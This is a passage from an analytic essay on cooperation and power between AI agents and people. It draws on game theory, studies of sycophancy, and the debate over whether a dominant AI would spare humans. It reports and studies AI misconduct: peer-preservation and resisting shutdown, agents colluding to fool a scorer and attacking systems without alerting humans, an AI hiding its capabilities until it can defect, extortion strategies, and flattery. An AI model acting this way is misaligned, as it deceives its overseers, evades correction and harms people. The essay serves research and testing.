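**Imitation of human stories** is a more plausible explanation for a system trained on human writing, which is full of comrades who refuse to betray each other. According to Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), the peer-preservation researchers consider this a likely cause. It could also explain why the mere presence of a peer made models resist their own shutdown, if the scene resembled stories about captives or rebels. But almost any social behaviour appears somewhere in human writing, so the explanation is hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which details of the scene should affect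 the models' behaviour.

The sociology researcher Or Rubin offers **compliance under pressure** as one of three explanations for the sacrifices in July, according to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Developers train models to be agreeable, and an agreeable agent may give in to other agents as it would to a user. One agent justified continuing the attack partly by saying that its peers were doing it. Pressure can't explain peer-preservation, because nobody asked the models to protect anyone. Rubin's other two explanations are human writing and training that rewards agents for a common objective.

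**Shared reward** is the best explanation for the agents that stopped checking each other. It also fits much of the July incident, since every agent with an impossible task would have benefited from a way to fool the scorer. *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) likewise found that agents colluded secretly when it gave them an advantage, even though the instructions described the tools for doing so as unfair and harmful to others. But shared reward is a poor explanation for the models that protected a peer from shutdown, because doing so worked against the goal they had been given.

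**Aversion to harm** could explain that case. Safety training may teach a model not to cause harm, according to Duke University, and the model may then treat deleting another AI as harm. The model would be mistaken about who can be harmed, but that wouldn't imply it prefers AIs to people. Aversion to harm can't explain the agents that broke into a company's systems.

The behaviours probably have different causes, and several could operate in the same agent. A designer's response should depend on the cause. Changing the reward would help against collusion to earn points, but might have no effect on a model that treats shutdown as killing.

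### Experiments that would separate them

A tester can start with a scenario in which an agent discovers that its work will lead to a loss for a peer, then change one feature at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to AIs | Replace the AI peer with a person who would lose just as much | The agent protects the AI more than the person |
| Imitation of stories | Keep the facts and stakes, but remove names, shared history and dramatic wording | Protection falls sharply |
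| Compliance under pressure | Have the peers urge the agent to report the problem | The agent reports it |
| Shared reward | Score each agent separately, so that helping the peer earns nothing | Cooperation falls |
| Aversion to harm | Make the loss temporary and fully reversible | The agent stops interfering |

People and programs don't face the same kind of shutdown, so the first comparison needs a loss that means the same for both, such as the deletion of a month's work. It should also include a copy of the agent, a model from another company and an ordinary program with no personality. If the agent protects copies more than other models, the tester should repeat the test without telling the agent which is which, to find out whether it recognises copies or only responds to the label.

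None of this measures how much people count when their interests conflict with those of AI agents. An agent that helps both people and AIs generously when it deals with them separately may still sacrifice a person when it has to choose. To find out, the tester can use the earlier method of raising the cost of helping until the agent stops, once for each kind of partner, in private and with the benefit fixed at 3. Suppose the agent will give up as much as 1.5 to help another AI but only 0.6 to help a person. By the sympathy formula, it gives the AI's payoff a weight of 0.5 and the person's a weight of 0.2. It should then be willing to make a person lose up to 2.5 points for every point that an AI gains. The tester can check this by offering it such trades.

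The test should also vary how the agent learns that its partner is human. Some versions should say so outright, and others should only imply it, for example by mentioning a customer who is waiting for a refund. Others should tell the agent only that there is a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance that its partner is a person. If the agent treats its partner much worse as soon as there is any doubt, its fairness depends on a certainty it will often lack. The test should also include an AI assistant acting on someone's behalf, since cheating the assistant harms that person.

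Finally, groups of agents need testing as well as individuals. A tester could give a group a shared task with a profitable shortcut that harms someone outside the group, and run it with and without a simple channel for contacting a person. If the agents report the harm only when they have the channel, a developer can fix much of the problem by providing one. If they don't use the channel but do warn each other about risks to the group, their concern for others doesn't extend to people outside it.

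## Judging whether cooperation would survive a large gap in power

In nearly all the games so far, a player who has been cheated can at least stop helping. People can stop helping today's AI systems, and can also switch them off. If AI systems came to have far more wealth, skill and force than people do, they might lose little if we stopped helping them.

### An old objection

In *Of Justice*, part of a book published in 1751, Hume imagines creatures that live among people and can reason, but are too weak to make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing, because we could take whatever we wanted. For Hume, people keep rules of justice because the rules are useful, and nobody needs to bargain with a creature that can't refuse. *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures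 could still obey orders and resent their position.

Hume's examples give little reason to rely on gentleness. Europeans imagined themselves as far above American Indians as people are above animals, and so stopped treating them with either justice or humanity. Their belief that they were superior was enough, whether or not it was accurate.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on mutual advantage. In his theory, rational people accept moral limits because each of them does better when everyone accepts them. They keep agreements even when breaking one would benefit them, because others can often tell who is disposed to cheat and will exclude cheaters, much as player 2 does in the envelope game. But someone who adds nothing to the joint gain has nothing to bargain with. Gauthier accepted that animals and some people with severe disabilities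 fall outside this kind of morality, which many philosophers consider a good reason to reject the theory. Even if the theory is wrong about morality, it may correctly predict how a purely self-interested AI would treat people who had nothing to offer it.

### How much retaliation has to hurt

Suppose two players cooperate until one of them defects, after which neither cooperates again. With a chance w of another round, cooperating throughout is worth R/(1 − w) to a player. Defecting brings T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if

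R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what the player gains at once by defecting. The denominator also includes R − P, which is what it loses in each later round. For equal players with b = 3 and c = 1, the condition is the familiar w ≥ c/b. For a stronger player, the payoffs change:

| Situation of the stronger player | T | R | P | Lowest sufficient w | Average number of rounds |
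|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger than its partner | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Can seize much more | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0.93 | 15 |
| Barely needs its partner | 3 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.91 | 11 |
| Both | 30 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.996 | 281 |
| Does as well alone | 3 | 2 | 2 | none | – |

In the last case, retaliation doesn't hurt the stronger player, so it can't deter that player from defecting, however long the relationship lasts. If P rises above R, for example because the stronger player can put its partner's land to better use, the stronger player gains by ending the cooperation.

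Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) prove in *Social dilemmas among unequals* that, for a broad class of repeated games, if this unforgiving strategy can't sustain full cooperation, no other strategy can. The condition also has to hold for each player separately, so even if the weaker player is eager to cooperate, that doesn't restrain the stronger one.

### Unequal players in models and experiments

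Hauser and colleagues' own game shows that some kinds of inequality do less damage than others. In every round, two players each receive an endowment and decide how much of it to contribute to a common pot. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and splits the total equally. A player with a productivity of 1.6 gets back 0.8 points for every point it contributes, so it loses by contributing unless this encourages its partner to contribute too. If e stands for a player's endowment and r for its productivity, player 1 has reason to contribute everything when

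w × r₂e₂/2 ≥ (1 − r₁/2) × e₁,

and the same must hold for player 2 with the numbers swapped. The last column of the table applies this condition to the five versions that Hauser and colleagues tested.

| Version | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest sufficient w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
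| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Richer player less productive | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | none |

In an experiment with 203 pairs of people, the pairs in which the richer player was also more productive created the largest surplus. Most of the richer players matched the share their partner gave, even though this meant giving three times as many points. When the richer player was less productive, they often matched only the number of points their partner gave, and cooperation soon broke down.

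An AI that was both richer and more productive than people would resemble the richer player in the successful pairs. But that player cooperates because it gets back 95 percent of whatever it contributes, so it has little to gain by holding back. The rules also prevent it from taking its partner's endowment. Even in these pairs, by the same condition, full cooperation becomes impossible once the richer player holds more than about 93 percent of the endowment. The limit is 80 percent if the players are equally productive.

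A stronger player may also keep cooperation going but take most of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that do this and called them extortionate. Suppose a player who helps loses 1 point (c = 1) and the other player gains 3 (b = 3). One extortionate strategy helps 60 percent of the time after the partner has helped, and never after the partner has refused. A partner that helps gives up 1 point and gets back an average of 1.8 in the next round, so it gains 0.8. Refusing brings it nothing, so it does best by helping every time. The extortioner then averages 2.4 points per round, three times as much as its partner and more than the 2 that full cooperation would bring. If the extortioner returned help only slightly more than a third of the time, its partner would gain almost nothing.

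The extortion strategy requires a memory of only one round, and Press and Dyson prove that a partner gains no advantage from having a longer memory. A partner that simply adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will give in. One that realises the extortioner might change its mind can hold out for better terms, though both lose points in the meantime. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention, holding out achieves nothing. A very capable AI's advantage would therefore come from predicting that people will give in and from being able to outwait them.

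People resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what they were playing against. The students cooperated 34 percent of the time with extortionate programs and 68 percent with generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners but less than the generous programs did. Students who cooperated less with the harshest programs lost about 1 cent for every 2.6 cents the program lost.

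This resistance may be weaker when people know they are dealing with a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people knew this and played more rounds. Extortion earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

Power also encourages people to extort others. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one student played prisoner's dilemmas with two others at once. In some groups, this central player could replace one of the others after every ten rounds. With that power, 13 of 29 central players became extortioners, compared with 1 of 17 without it. The extortioners earned 27 cents per interaction and their partners 16, whereas both sides earned 22 cents in the groups where the powerful player didn't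 extort. Extortioners soon replaced the few partners who fought back. Partner choice thus protects whoever can choose, and that may not be people once an AI can easily do without any particular person.

AI systems that extorted people might not face the problem that theorists think could stop extortion from spreading in a mixed population. Two extortioners who meet end up defecting against each other, so a population of them does badly. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything (2012)* considers extortioners that avoid this by recognising their own kind, and argues that their opponents would evolve to defeat the recognition. But AI systems would be bargaining with people, so they would not have to extort one another. A tester should therefore record how the two sides divide the gains, as well as how often they cooperate.

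### Why a stronger AI might still keep its bargains

**People may stay useful.** Economists point out that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 1,000 designs or make 100 repairs, while a person can produce one design or make one repair. A repair takes the AI as long as ten designs, but takes the person only as long as one. Both therefore gain if the AI gives the person more than one but fewer than ten designs for each repair.

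This makes R larger than P, but perhaps not by much. Eight hours of repairs would save the AI at most 80 designs. If it could use the person's land and electricity to run another copy of itself for one hour, it would gain 1,000 designs. The principle economists call comparative advantage explains why the AI would prefer trade to no contact with people, but not why it would prefer trade to taking what they own.

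**Rights could make trade worth more.** In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and advanced AI systems with their own goals would start out in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would have reason to attack first. In their view, if the law let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, the systems could profit from peaceful trade for a long time and would lose those profits by attacking. They would also have less to fear from people.

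In the formula, rights raise R. With T = 30 and P = 1.9, raising R from 2 to 10 lowers the required w from 0.996 to 0.71. But a court protects people only if it can enforce its judgments against the stronger side. Property rights would also let AI systems accumulate wealth, which could eventually raise T and P. The proposal is more convincing for AI systems that still need people than for those that could ignore a court, though it might give people time to find something more lasting.

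**Other AI systems might enforce bargains.** If their punishment made a traitor lose 10 points in every later round, a w of 0.7 would be enough to sustain cooperation even with T = 30. AI systems that traded with one another might punish traitors to avoid setting a precedent for seizing property. Similarly, pensioners keep their savings after they stop working partly because everyone else depends on the same property law.

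AI systems could also agree to respect one another's property and ignore ours. Societies with elaborate property law have kept slaves. Hume observes that united men are strong enough to subjugate women, but that women can commonly break up the alliance by winning over individual men. People might similarly benefit from divisions among AI systems, though copies of one model are less likely to be divided. When agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some refused to take part, but none alerted a human.

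**The AI may be unsure of its power.** Suppose an AI values continued cooperation at 20 points, a successful attack at 30, and a failed attack at -100. It would attack only if it thought its chance of success was above 92 percent. Developers can help keep its estimate below that level, for instance by not telling it about every safeguard.

If the AI's power is growing, however, it can wait until it no longer needs to cooperate, and it will behave well in the meantime whatever its motives. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that shifts in power can cause wars for a related reason, because a rising country can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. People who expected an AI to become dominant would have reason to restrict it early, and the AI would have reason to hide how capable it had become. If the AI's power grows gradually, people will have time to act as long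 as they can measure that growth.

### Relationships in nature that span a gap

Some animals cooperate with partners they could easily destroy. A grouper lets a small cleaner fish swim into its mouth to eat parasites. Swallowing the cleaner would give the grouper one mouthful but end the cleaning, so T is small and P is well below R. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism. The stronger partner often makes sure the weaker one stays useful. Soybean plants house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, and in a 2003 experiment, Toby Kiers and colleagues found that the plants penalise bacteria that stop doing so, probably by cutting their oxygen supply. A mutualism between AI systems and people would last as long as people had something to contribute.

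Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They now reproduce only inside our cells, and the cells can't live without them, so neither would gain by destroying the other. If AI systems could not keep running without people, they would have a similar reason to keep us alive. But companies are trying to build systems that need less human help, and a capable AI might find its own way to stop depending on people.

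People also feed and protect domesticated animals that they could overpower, but this care depends on usefulness too. The number of horses in the United States fell from over 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, as engines replaced them. Chickens outnumber every other bird, but most live in crowded sheds and die young, so a large population does not imply good lives. While people are still in charge, they can favour gentle AI systems, as their ancestors favoured gentle dogs. But dogs never became more powerful than their breeders, so they provide no evidence that tameness would last if they did.

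### Maternal instincts

Parental care differs from these cases because a baby doesn't have to be useful to receive it, which makes it attractive to Hinton. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any capable AI to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. He therefore thinks people can't rely on dominating it, and hopes for an AI with a maternal instinct instead. He predicts that most of these AI "mothers" would want to keep the instinct.

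The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human care depends on a body and its chemistry, including hormones such as oxytocin, which computers lack. This is a good reason not to expect maternal feeling to appear by itself in a machine. It is a weaker argument against building an AI to serve the same purpose, since an AI might protect people reliably without feeling what a mother feels.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected the comparison for a different reason and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense, such as by crying to be fed. She decides where they live, and she will pull a toddler away from a hot stove however loudly it protests. An AI with a perfect maternal instinct might keep people safe but overrule them whenever it thought it knew better.

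Maternal care in animals also has limits, even though it evolved because mothers and their young share genes. In 1974, Robert Trivers pointed out that a mother is equally related to all her young, while each of them is more closely related to itself than to its siblings. Selection therefore favours mothers who wean a baby sooner than would be best for that baby's own genes, so that they can invest in the next one. Some mothers abandon or kill young that are unlikely to survive.

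In animals, shared genes also maintain the instinct, but an AI that neglected people could make as many copies of itself as a caring one, unless people or other AI systems stopped it. If each generation of AI systems passed its concern for people to the next with 99 percent reliability, and nothing restored that concern once it was lost, the chance of it surviving 100 generations would be only 37 percent. Hinton's prediction that a caring AI would want to preserve its instinct covers deliberate changes but not accidental ones. He also expects this only of most AI mothers, so people might need the caring ones to protect them from the rest.

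### Whether a little kindness would be enough

A powerful AI might need only a little kindness toward people, far less than a mother's love, for them to survive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, argued this to Soares in an online exchange in 2023. He defined kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would spend on giving existing weak creatures what they want. Keeping people alive could require a tiny share. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so an AI that controlled all the Sun's energy could give people a millionth of it, and they would have over 2,000 times what Earth receives now.

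Christiano observed that people spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have been able to study, so he thought it unreasonable to be almost certain that an AI would have no kindness at all. Selection against such a small amount of kindness would also be weak. Soares and others had listed many accidents of human history that made people kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others. Christiano replied that having so many separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. Developers also train AI models to imitate people and reward them for appearing kind, which might make them kind too.

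He conceded that kindness would eventually disappear if training continued long enough on tasks where it was a serious handicap. He disputed that an AI takeover would mean certain death, but he still put the chance that it would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

Soares accepted that a trillionth of an AI's resources might be enough if the AI cared in exactly the right way. But he thought there were many ways to care about what weak creatures want, and that most of them were bad for the creatures. An AI might immediately grant people's wishes, including ones that would ruin them, or it might reshape people to make them easier to satisfy. He doubted that even humans have the kind of concern Christiano described. He guessed that if we met a young alien species, we would try to teach it friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted.

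Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes noticing when someone hates your way of helping and trying another way, and that avoiding murder doesn't require a complete theory of what people would want after ideal reflection. Soares moved slightly towards him, granting at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that a random AI would keep people around and alter them instead of killing them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different doubt, that an AI that thought about kindness for long enough might see no reason to favour existing people over better ones it could create.

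Part of this disagreement depends on how the concern enters the agent's goals. With the earlier sympathy formula, U = x + s·y, where x and y are now the resources that go to the AI's own aims and to people, an agent with s equal to a millionth gives people nothing. Every unit does more for U if the agent keeps it. Suppose instead that

U = (1 − k)·log x + k·log y.

Each further unit now adds less than the one before, and the agent gives people exactly the share k. If k is a millionth, they get a millionth of everything. Christiano's argument depends on something like the second formula. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in effect assumes the first when he points out that a billionaire won't give a stranger $77 just because it is less than a billionth of his fortune. Nobody knows which formula better describes the concern for people that training might produce.

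Christiano argues persuasively that small amounts of kindness in an AI are hard to rule out. But kindness requires little sacrifice only when people aren't in the way. We protect some wild animals but farm billions of other animals because we want what farming gives us. An AI that wanted to cover Earth with factories would give up much more by leaving people in place than by setting aside a little energy for them somewhere else.

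### Tests that researchers can run now

No current test can give an AI real dominance over humanity, but researchers can change the balance of power inside a game. An agent could play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner that stops cooperating for good once the agent defects. The agent would be told that each round has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. After ten rounds with the usual payoffs, the tester would begin to raise T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperating partner. An agent that cares only about its own score should defect once T passes 10, according to the retaliation condition. An agent with a sympathy weight of ½ should keep cooperating until T reaches 15.5, provided that its partner still loses only 1 when betrayed. In another version, T would stay at 3 while the tester raised P, the payoff when both defect, and the self-interested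 agent should defect once P passed 1.75.

The tester should run each version with and without advance notice. An agent that cooperates for longer when it knows its power is about to grow may be waiting for a better opportunity to defect. The tester can also vary the chance that the weaker partner will regain its power. If the agent treats a helpless partner well when that chance is 50 percent and badly when it is zero, it probably cooperated out of fear of revenge.

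Testers could use Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski's experiment to check whether an AI agent extorts its partners. The agent would play with two partners at once, and in half of the games it could replace them. It would meet the experiment's definition of an extortioner if it cooperated at least 10 percent less than its partners while still making it worthwhile for them to cooperate. Testers should use human partners as well as AI ones, since people may resist a machine's demands less than a person's.

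To test for slight kindness, the tester could make the partner completely helpless and deduct points from the agent for leaving it alone, with the deduction rising from 0.001 points to 1. This would show how much the agent would give up to be kind. The agent should also be able to choose whether to help by giving the partner what it asked for, giving it something the agent considered better, or replacing it with a partner that was easier to please. Soares's worry would gain support if the agent often chose to replace a partner that had asked to be left alone.

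An agent may treat all of this as a game and behave differently when its power is real. In a more realistic test, an agent and a person would share control of a small budget, and the agent would get sole control halfway through the work. Both would have a use for the money, and the person would already have told the agent what they needed it for. But the developer could still reverse whatever the agent did, and a capable agent would probably know that.

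## What happens when users choose between AI products

For now, people can switch from one AI product to another. Partner choice may have helped make humans trustworthy, and millions of users choosing among AI products might put similar pressure on developers.

### What a market in partners requires

The biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed the theory of biological markets in the mid-1990s. They argued that when animals can choose their partners, supply and demand affect how well each partner gets treated. The cleaner fish described earlier are an example. A cleaner would rather bite off a client's nutritious mucus than eat the client's parasites. A client that ranges widely can go to another cleaner after a bite, but one with a small territory has to return to the same cleaner. When both are waiting, cleaners tend to serve the wide-ranging client first.

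A market in AI products works like this only if users can detect an untrustworthy product and are free to leave it, which are also the conditions for keeping selfish AI from spreading. Users also have to care enough to leave, and they need to hear about other people's experiences, because each user sees only a tiny part of what a product does.

Suppose that a developer spends 1 per user to make its AI trustworthy and earns an extra 4 from each user who can detect that trustworthiness. If a share q of users can detect it, the developer gains an average of 4q − 1 per user, so the spending is profitable only when more than a quarter of users can detect it.

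That calculation assumes that everyone who detects the difference acts on it. If 60 percent of users can tell, 70 percent of those are free to leave, and half of those care enough to do so, only 21 percent respond and the developer loses money by being trustworthy. Word of mouth could prevent that loss. If one in ten of the remaining users hears from the others and acts on what they say, the share rises to 29 percent.

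### Learning which partners to trust

*Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, tests whether people choosing between human and AI partners can tell which will be more cooperative. In each round, a selector could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates, who would receive triple the amount. Each candidate had already decided how many of the 30 points to return if chosen. The selector could ask each candidate a question before choosing.

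The AI candidates ran on GPT-4o and returned about 19 points on average, while the human candidates returned about 11. Selectors who weren't told that some candidates were bots chose people and bots about equally often. The bots' replies were two and a half times as long as the humans', which could have helped selectors tell them apart, but selectors expected nearly the same return from both. By the last round, they expected about 4 points more from people than people gave. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the selectors credited humans with the bots' generosity.

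In a second study, labels showed who was a bot. Selectors chose humans 59 percent of the time in the first two rounds, but over the last five they chose bots 58 percent of the time. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reversal in a larger set of three experiments with 975 participants.

This is encouraging, because people overcame an initial prejudice within ten rounds. But the selectors saw exactly how many points each candidate had offered to return, while someone who asks a chatbot about a pension may not find out for decades whether the advice was good. The labels also only separated bots from people, and the bots all ran on the same model. In a real market, a dishonest product could benefit from other AI products' good reputation. Finally, the bots couldn't learn, so the experiment tested whether people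 choose well, but not whether their choices make AI more trustworthy.

People may also be slow to leave an AI that fails to cooperate. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *AI与人谁更可信?* ("Who is more trustworthy, AI or people?"), had adults play a repeated trust game with AI and human partners. Participants trusted both about equally at first. As the game went on, they invested more with the AI than with people, were more willing to keep investing after a loss, and adjusted less when it failed to cooperate.

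A small difference in how much users lower their trust after a betrayal can greatly change how many betrayals they tolerate. Suppose a user thinks a partner is 80 percent likely to be honest, and leaves when that estimate drops below 50 percent. The user leaves after two betrayals if each one cuts the estimate by 30 percent of its current value, and after five if each one cuts it by 10 percent.

Other research suggests the opposite. *A race to belief* (2025) found that people quickly came to favour AI over human informants on factual matters, and it warns that they may do so without enough scrutiny. It also describes trust in AI as known to collapse rapidly after errors. But a user who isn't looking for errors will react only to the obvious ones.

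### Users, developers and regulators

Users who trust an AI product can save the time it takes to check it. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) built an evolutionary model of this choice in *Trust or Check?*. In the model, developers make either safe or unsafe AI. Some users never adopt it, some always adopt it without checking, and others check and stop using a product once they find it unsafe. Some of those who check do so less often after a run of good experiences.

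Suppose a developer earns 4 per round from each user, safety costs 1 per round, and a relationship lasts up to ten rounds. A safe developer earns 3 per round from everyone who adopts its product. An unsafe one earns 4 per round from trusting users but averages only 0.4 from users who check for safety, because they leave after the first round. Without any fines, safety is more profitable when at least 28 percent of users check. This threshold falls towards 25 percent as relationships get longer.

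Once nearly all products are safe, users who never check do slightly better than those who do, so fewer users check, until developers can profit by cutting corners. A fine of 1.5 per round for unsafe developers can prevent this. They then earn at most 2.5, so developers do better by being safe even when nobody checks.

Bashir and colleagues found that their simulated markets ended up in one of three states: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that nearly everybody adopts, or safe AI that nearly everybody adopts. Markets reached the safe state when fines exceeded the cost of safety and users could still afford to check occasionally. Fines alone weren't enough, because if users have given up on AI, a developer who makes it safe pays for safety and sells nothing. Some users therefore have to be willing to try a product and find out whether it is safe.

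Fines also require a regulator willing to impose them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators with interests of their own, such as private audit firms. In the basic model, regulators receive funding whenever people adopt AI, whether or not the regulators have enforced the rules. Because enforcement costs money, a self-interested regulator never enforces the rules, however large the fines for developers are.

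One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but this incentive weakens as developers improve. Suppose enforcement costs a regulator 1, and catching an unsafe developer brings it 4 after expenses. When everyone uses AI, enforcement is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of developers are unsafe. The other remedy is to publish each regulator's record and let users refuse AI overseen by a bad regulator. If funding is worth 2 per user and all developers comply, a regulator gains by enforcing if more than half of users would adopt AI under a good regulator. Alalawi and colleagues found that this second remedy produces safe AI if enforcement isn't too expensive.

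In Bashir and colleagues' model, a user who checks a product always finds out whether it is safe. Flattery is harder to detect, because a flattering answer may be what the user hoped for.

### When users prefer the flatterer

OpenAI began releasing its flattering GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. The company released the update because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

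User choice therefore worked against trustworthiness both in training and in the decision to release. It also helped correct the mistake, since OpenAI reversed course after two days of monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it. But this flattery was extreme, and a milder form might have pleased users without alarming anybody. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more to long-term satisfaction. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw flattery as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix.

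Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common milder flattery is and how people respond to it. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models' responses contradicted that verdict in 51 percent of cases.

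In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Half got a version that took their side. Compared with the others, they felt 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9 percent higher, trusted the model more, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. Participants called this version "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other one.

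The other model, however, was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer a supporter to a harsh critic, but they might like a tactful, honest adviser as much as a flatterer. Participants also stated their intentions after a single conversation, before they could find out whether the advice had damaged a friendship.

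Newer data support the main finding. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in the version published in Science, covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single exchange again made people less willing to take responsibility. The models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

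Suppose the developer in the earlier example could instead make its product flattering at no cost, which would bring in 2 from each user who can't tell flattery from good advice. Trustworthiness still brings in 4q − 1 per user, but flattery brings in 2(1 − q), so trustworthiness pays better only if more than half of users can tell the difference. A product can become flattering without its developer intending it, as the models trained to win over simulated audiences illustrate.

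Users may be especially drawn to AI products that seem to care about them. PsyPost reports a study of investment advice in which people's decisions depended more on whether they felt the adviser cared about their finances than on how well it could analyse data. Giving an AI adviser a name made people less reluctant to take its advice.

### Loyalty to the user

Even users who could see through all flattery would choose an AI that is good to them, whether or not it is good to others. Suppose a tenant can choose one of two assistants to negotiate the rent. One is honest with the landlord. The other invents a rival offer, which costs the landlord three times as much as it saves the tenant. The second assistant is better for the tenant, and the landlord has no say in which one the tenant chooses.

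Choosing an assistant is more like hiring a lawyer than choosing a partner in a small community, where the man a hunter cheats today may be looking for a hunting companion tomorrow. If everyone hires an assistant like the tenant's, each person gains 1 from their own assistant and loses 3 to someone else's. They would all be better off with honest assistants, but each would still gain 1 by switching to a dishonest one. The prisoner's dilemma is then between the people choosing the assistants rather than between the assistants themselves.

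In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the other person in the quarrel is an outsider of this kind. The flattering model mentioned that person and their point of view less often, and the user became less willing to make amends, but only the user rated the answers.

Developers might also favour their own customers. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) describes a hypothetical carmaker that programs its self-driving cars to be especially courteous to cars of the same brand. This would be good advertising and would turn customers into an in-group.

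### Simulated people in charge of AI agents

Hintze and Adami used simulations to study what people would do if they could decide how the AI agents around them behave. Groups of five play a public goods game like the earlier ones, in which each member can contribute 1 point. With a multiplier of 3, a contributor gets back only 0.6 points, so a player gains from contributing only if the multiplier exceeds 5. AI agents replace some of a player's four neighbours. The population of 1,024 players evolves over 10,000 generations, with higher-scoring players leaving more copies of themselves.

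Under one of the three policies Hintze and Adami compared, the agents always had to cooperate, and the players themselves were no more inclined to contribute. Under another, players could set the agents' behaviour, and they made the agents contribute while keeping their own points. If two of a player's neighbours are contributing agents and the multiplier is 3, the player nets 1.2 points if it keeps its own points, but only 0.8 if it contributes too.

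Only the third policy changed the players' behaviour. If each agent copies the player's own choice, a contribution brings back a share of the agents' contributions as well. With agents in a share ρ of the four neighbouring places, contributing pays when

multiplier ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

If half of the neighbours are agents, the multiplier only has to reach about 1.7 instead of 5. This effect again comes from reciprocity, since the agents treat people the way those people treat the group.

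The Michigan State University press release about the research, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, claims that player control "made the situation worse". The 2024 paper doesn't support this, because the players' own threshold for contributing stayed the same and the agents' contributions could raise the total.

The simulations had no human participants, and the agents' contributions came out of their own payoffs, not their controllers'. A real assistant that gives money away is usually giving away its owner's money. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment with people in which cooperation and group success rose when participants handed their decisions to an agent that played for them. When an agent makes a person's choices for them, the person has no separate chance to defect. The benefit was smaller in groups that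 mixed people with agents.

Copying also requires agents to know what people have done. Hintze and Adami assume that agents know this perfectly and never make mistakes. An agent that mirrors a selfish person will also be selfish, which may be a poor way to treat someone who only seems selfish because they can't contribute.

### Audits, incident records and easier switching

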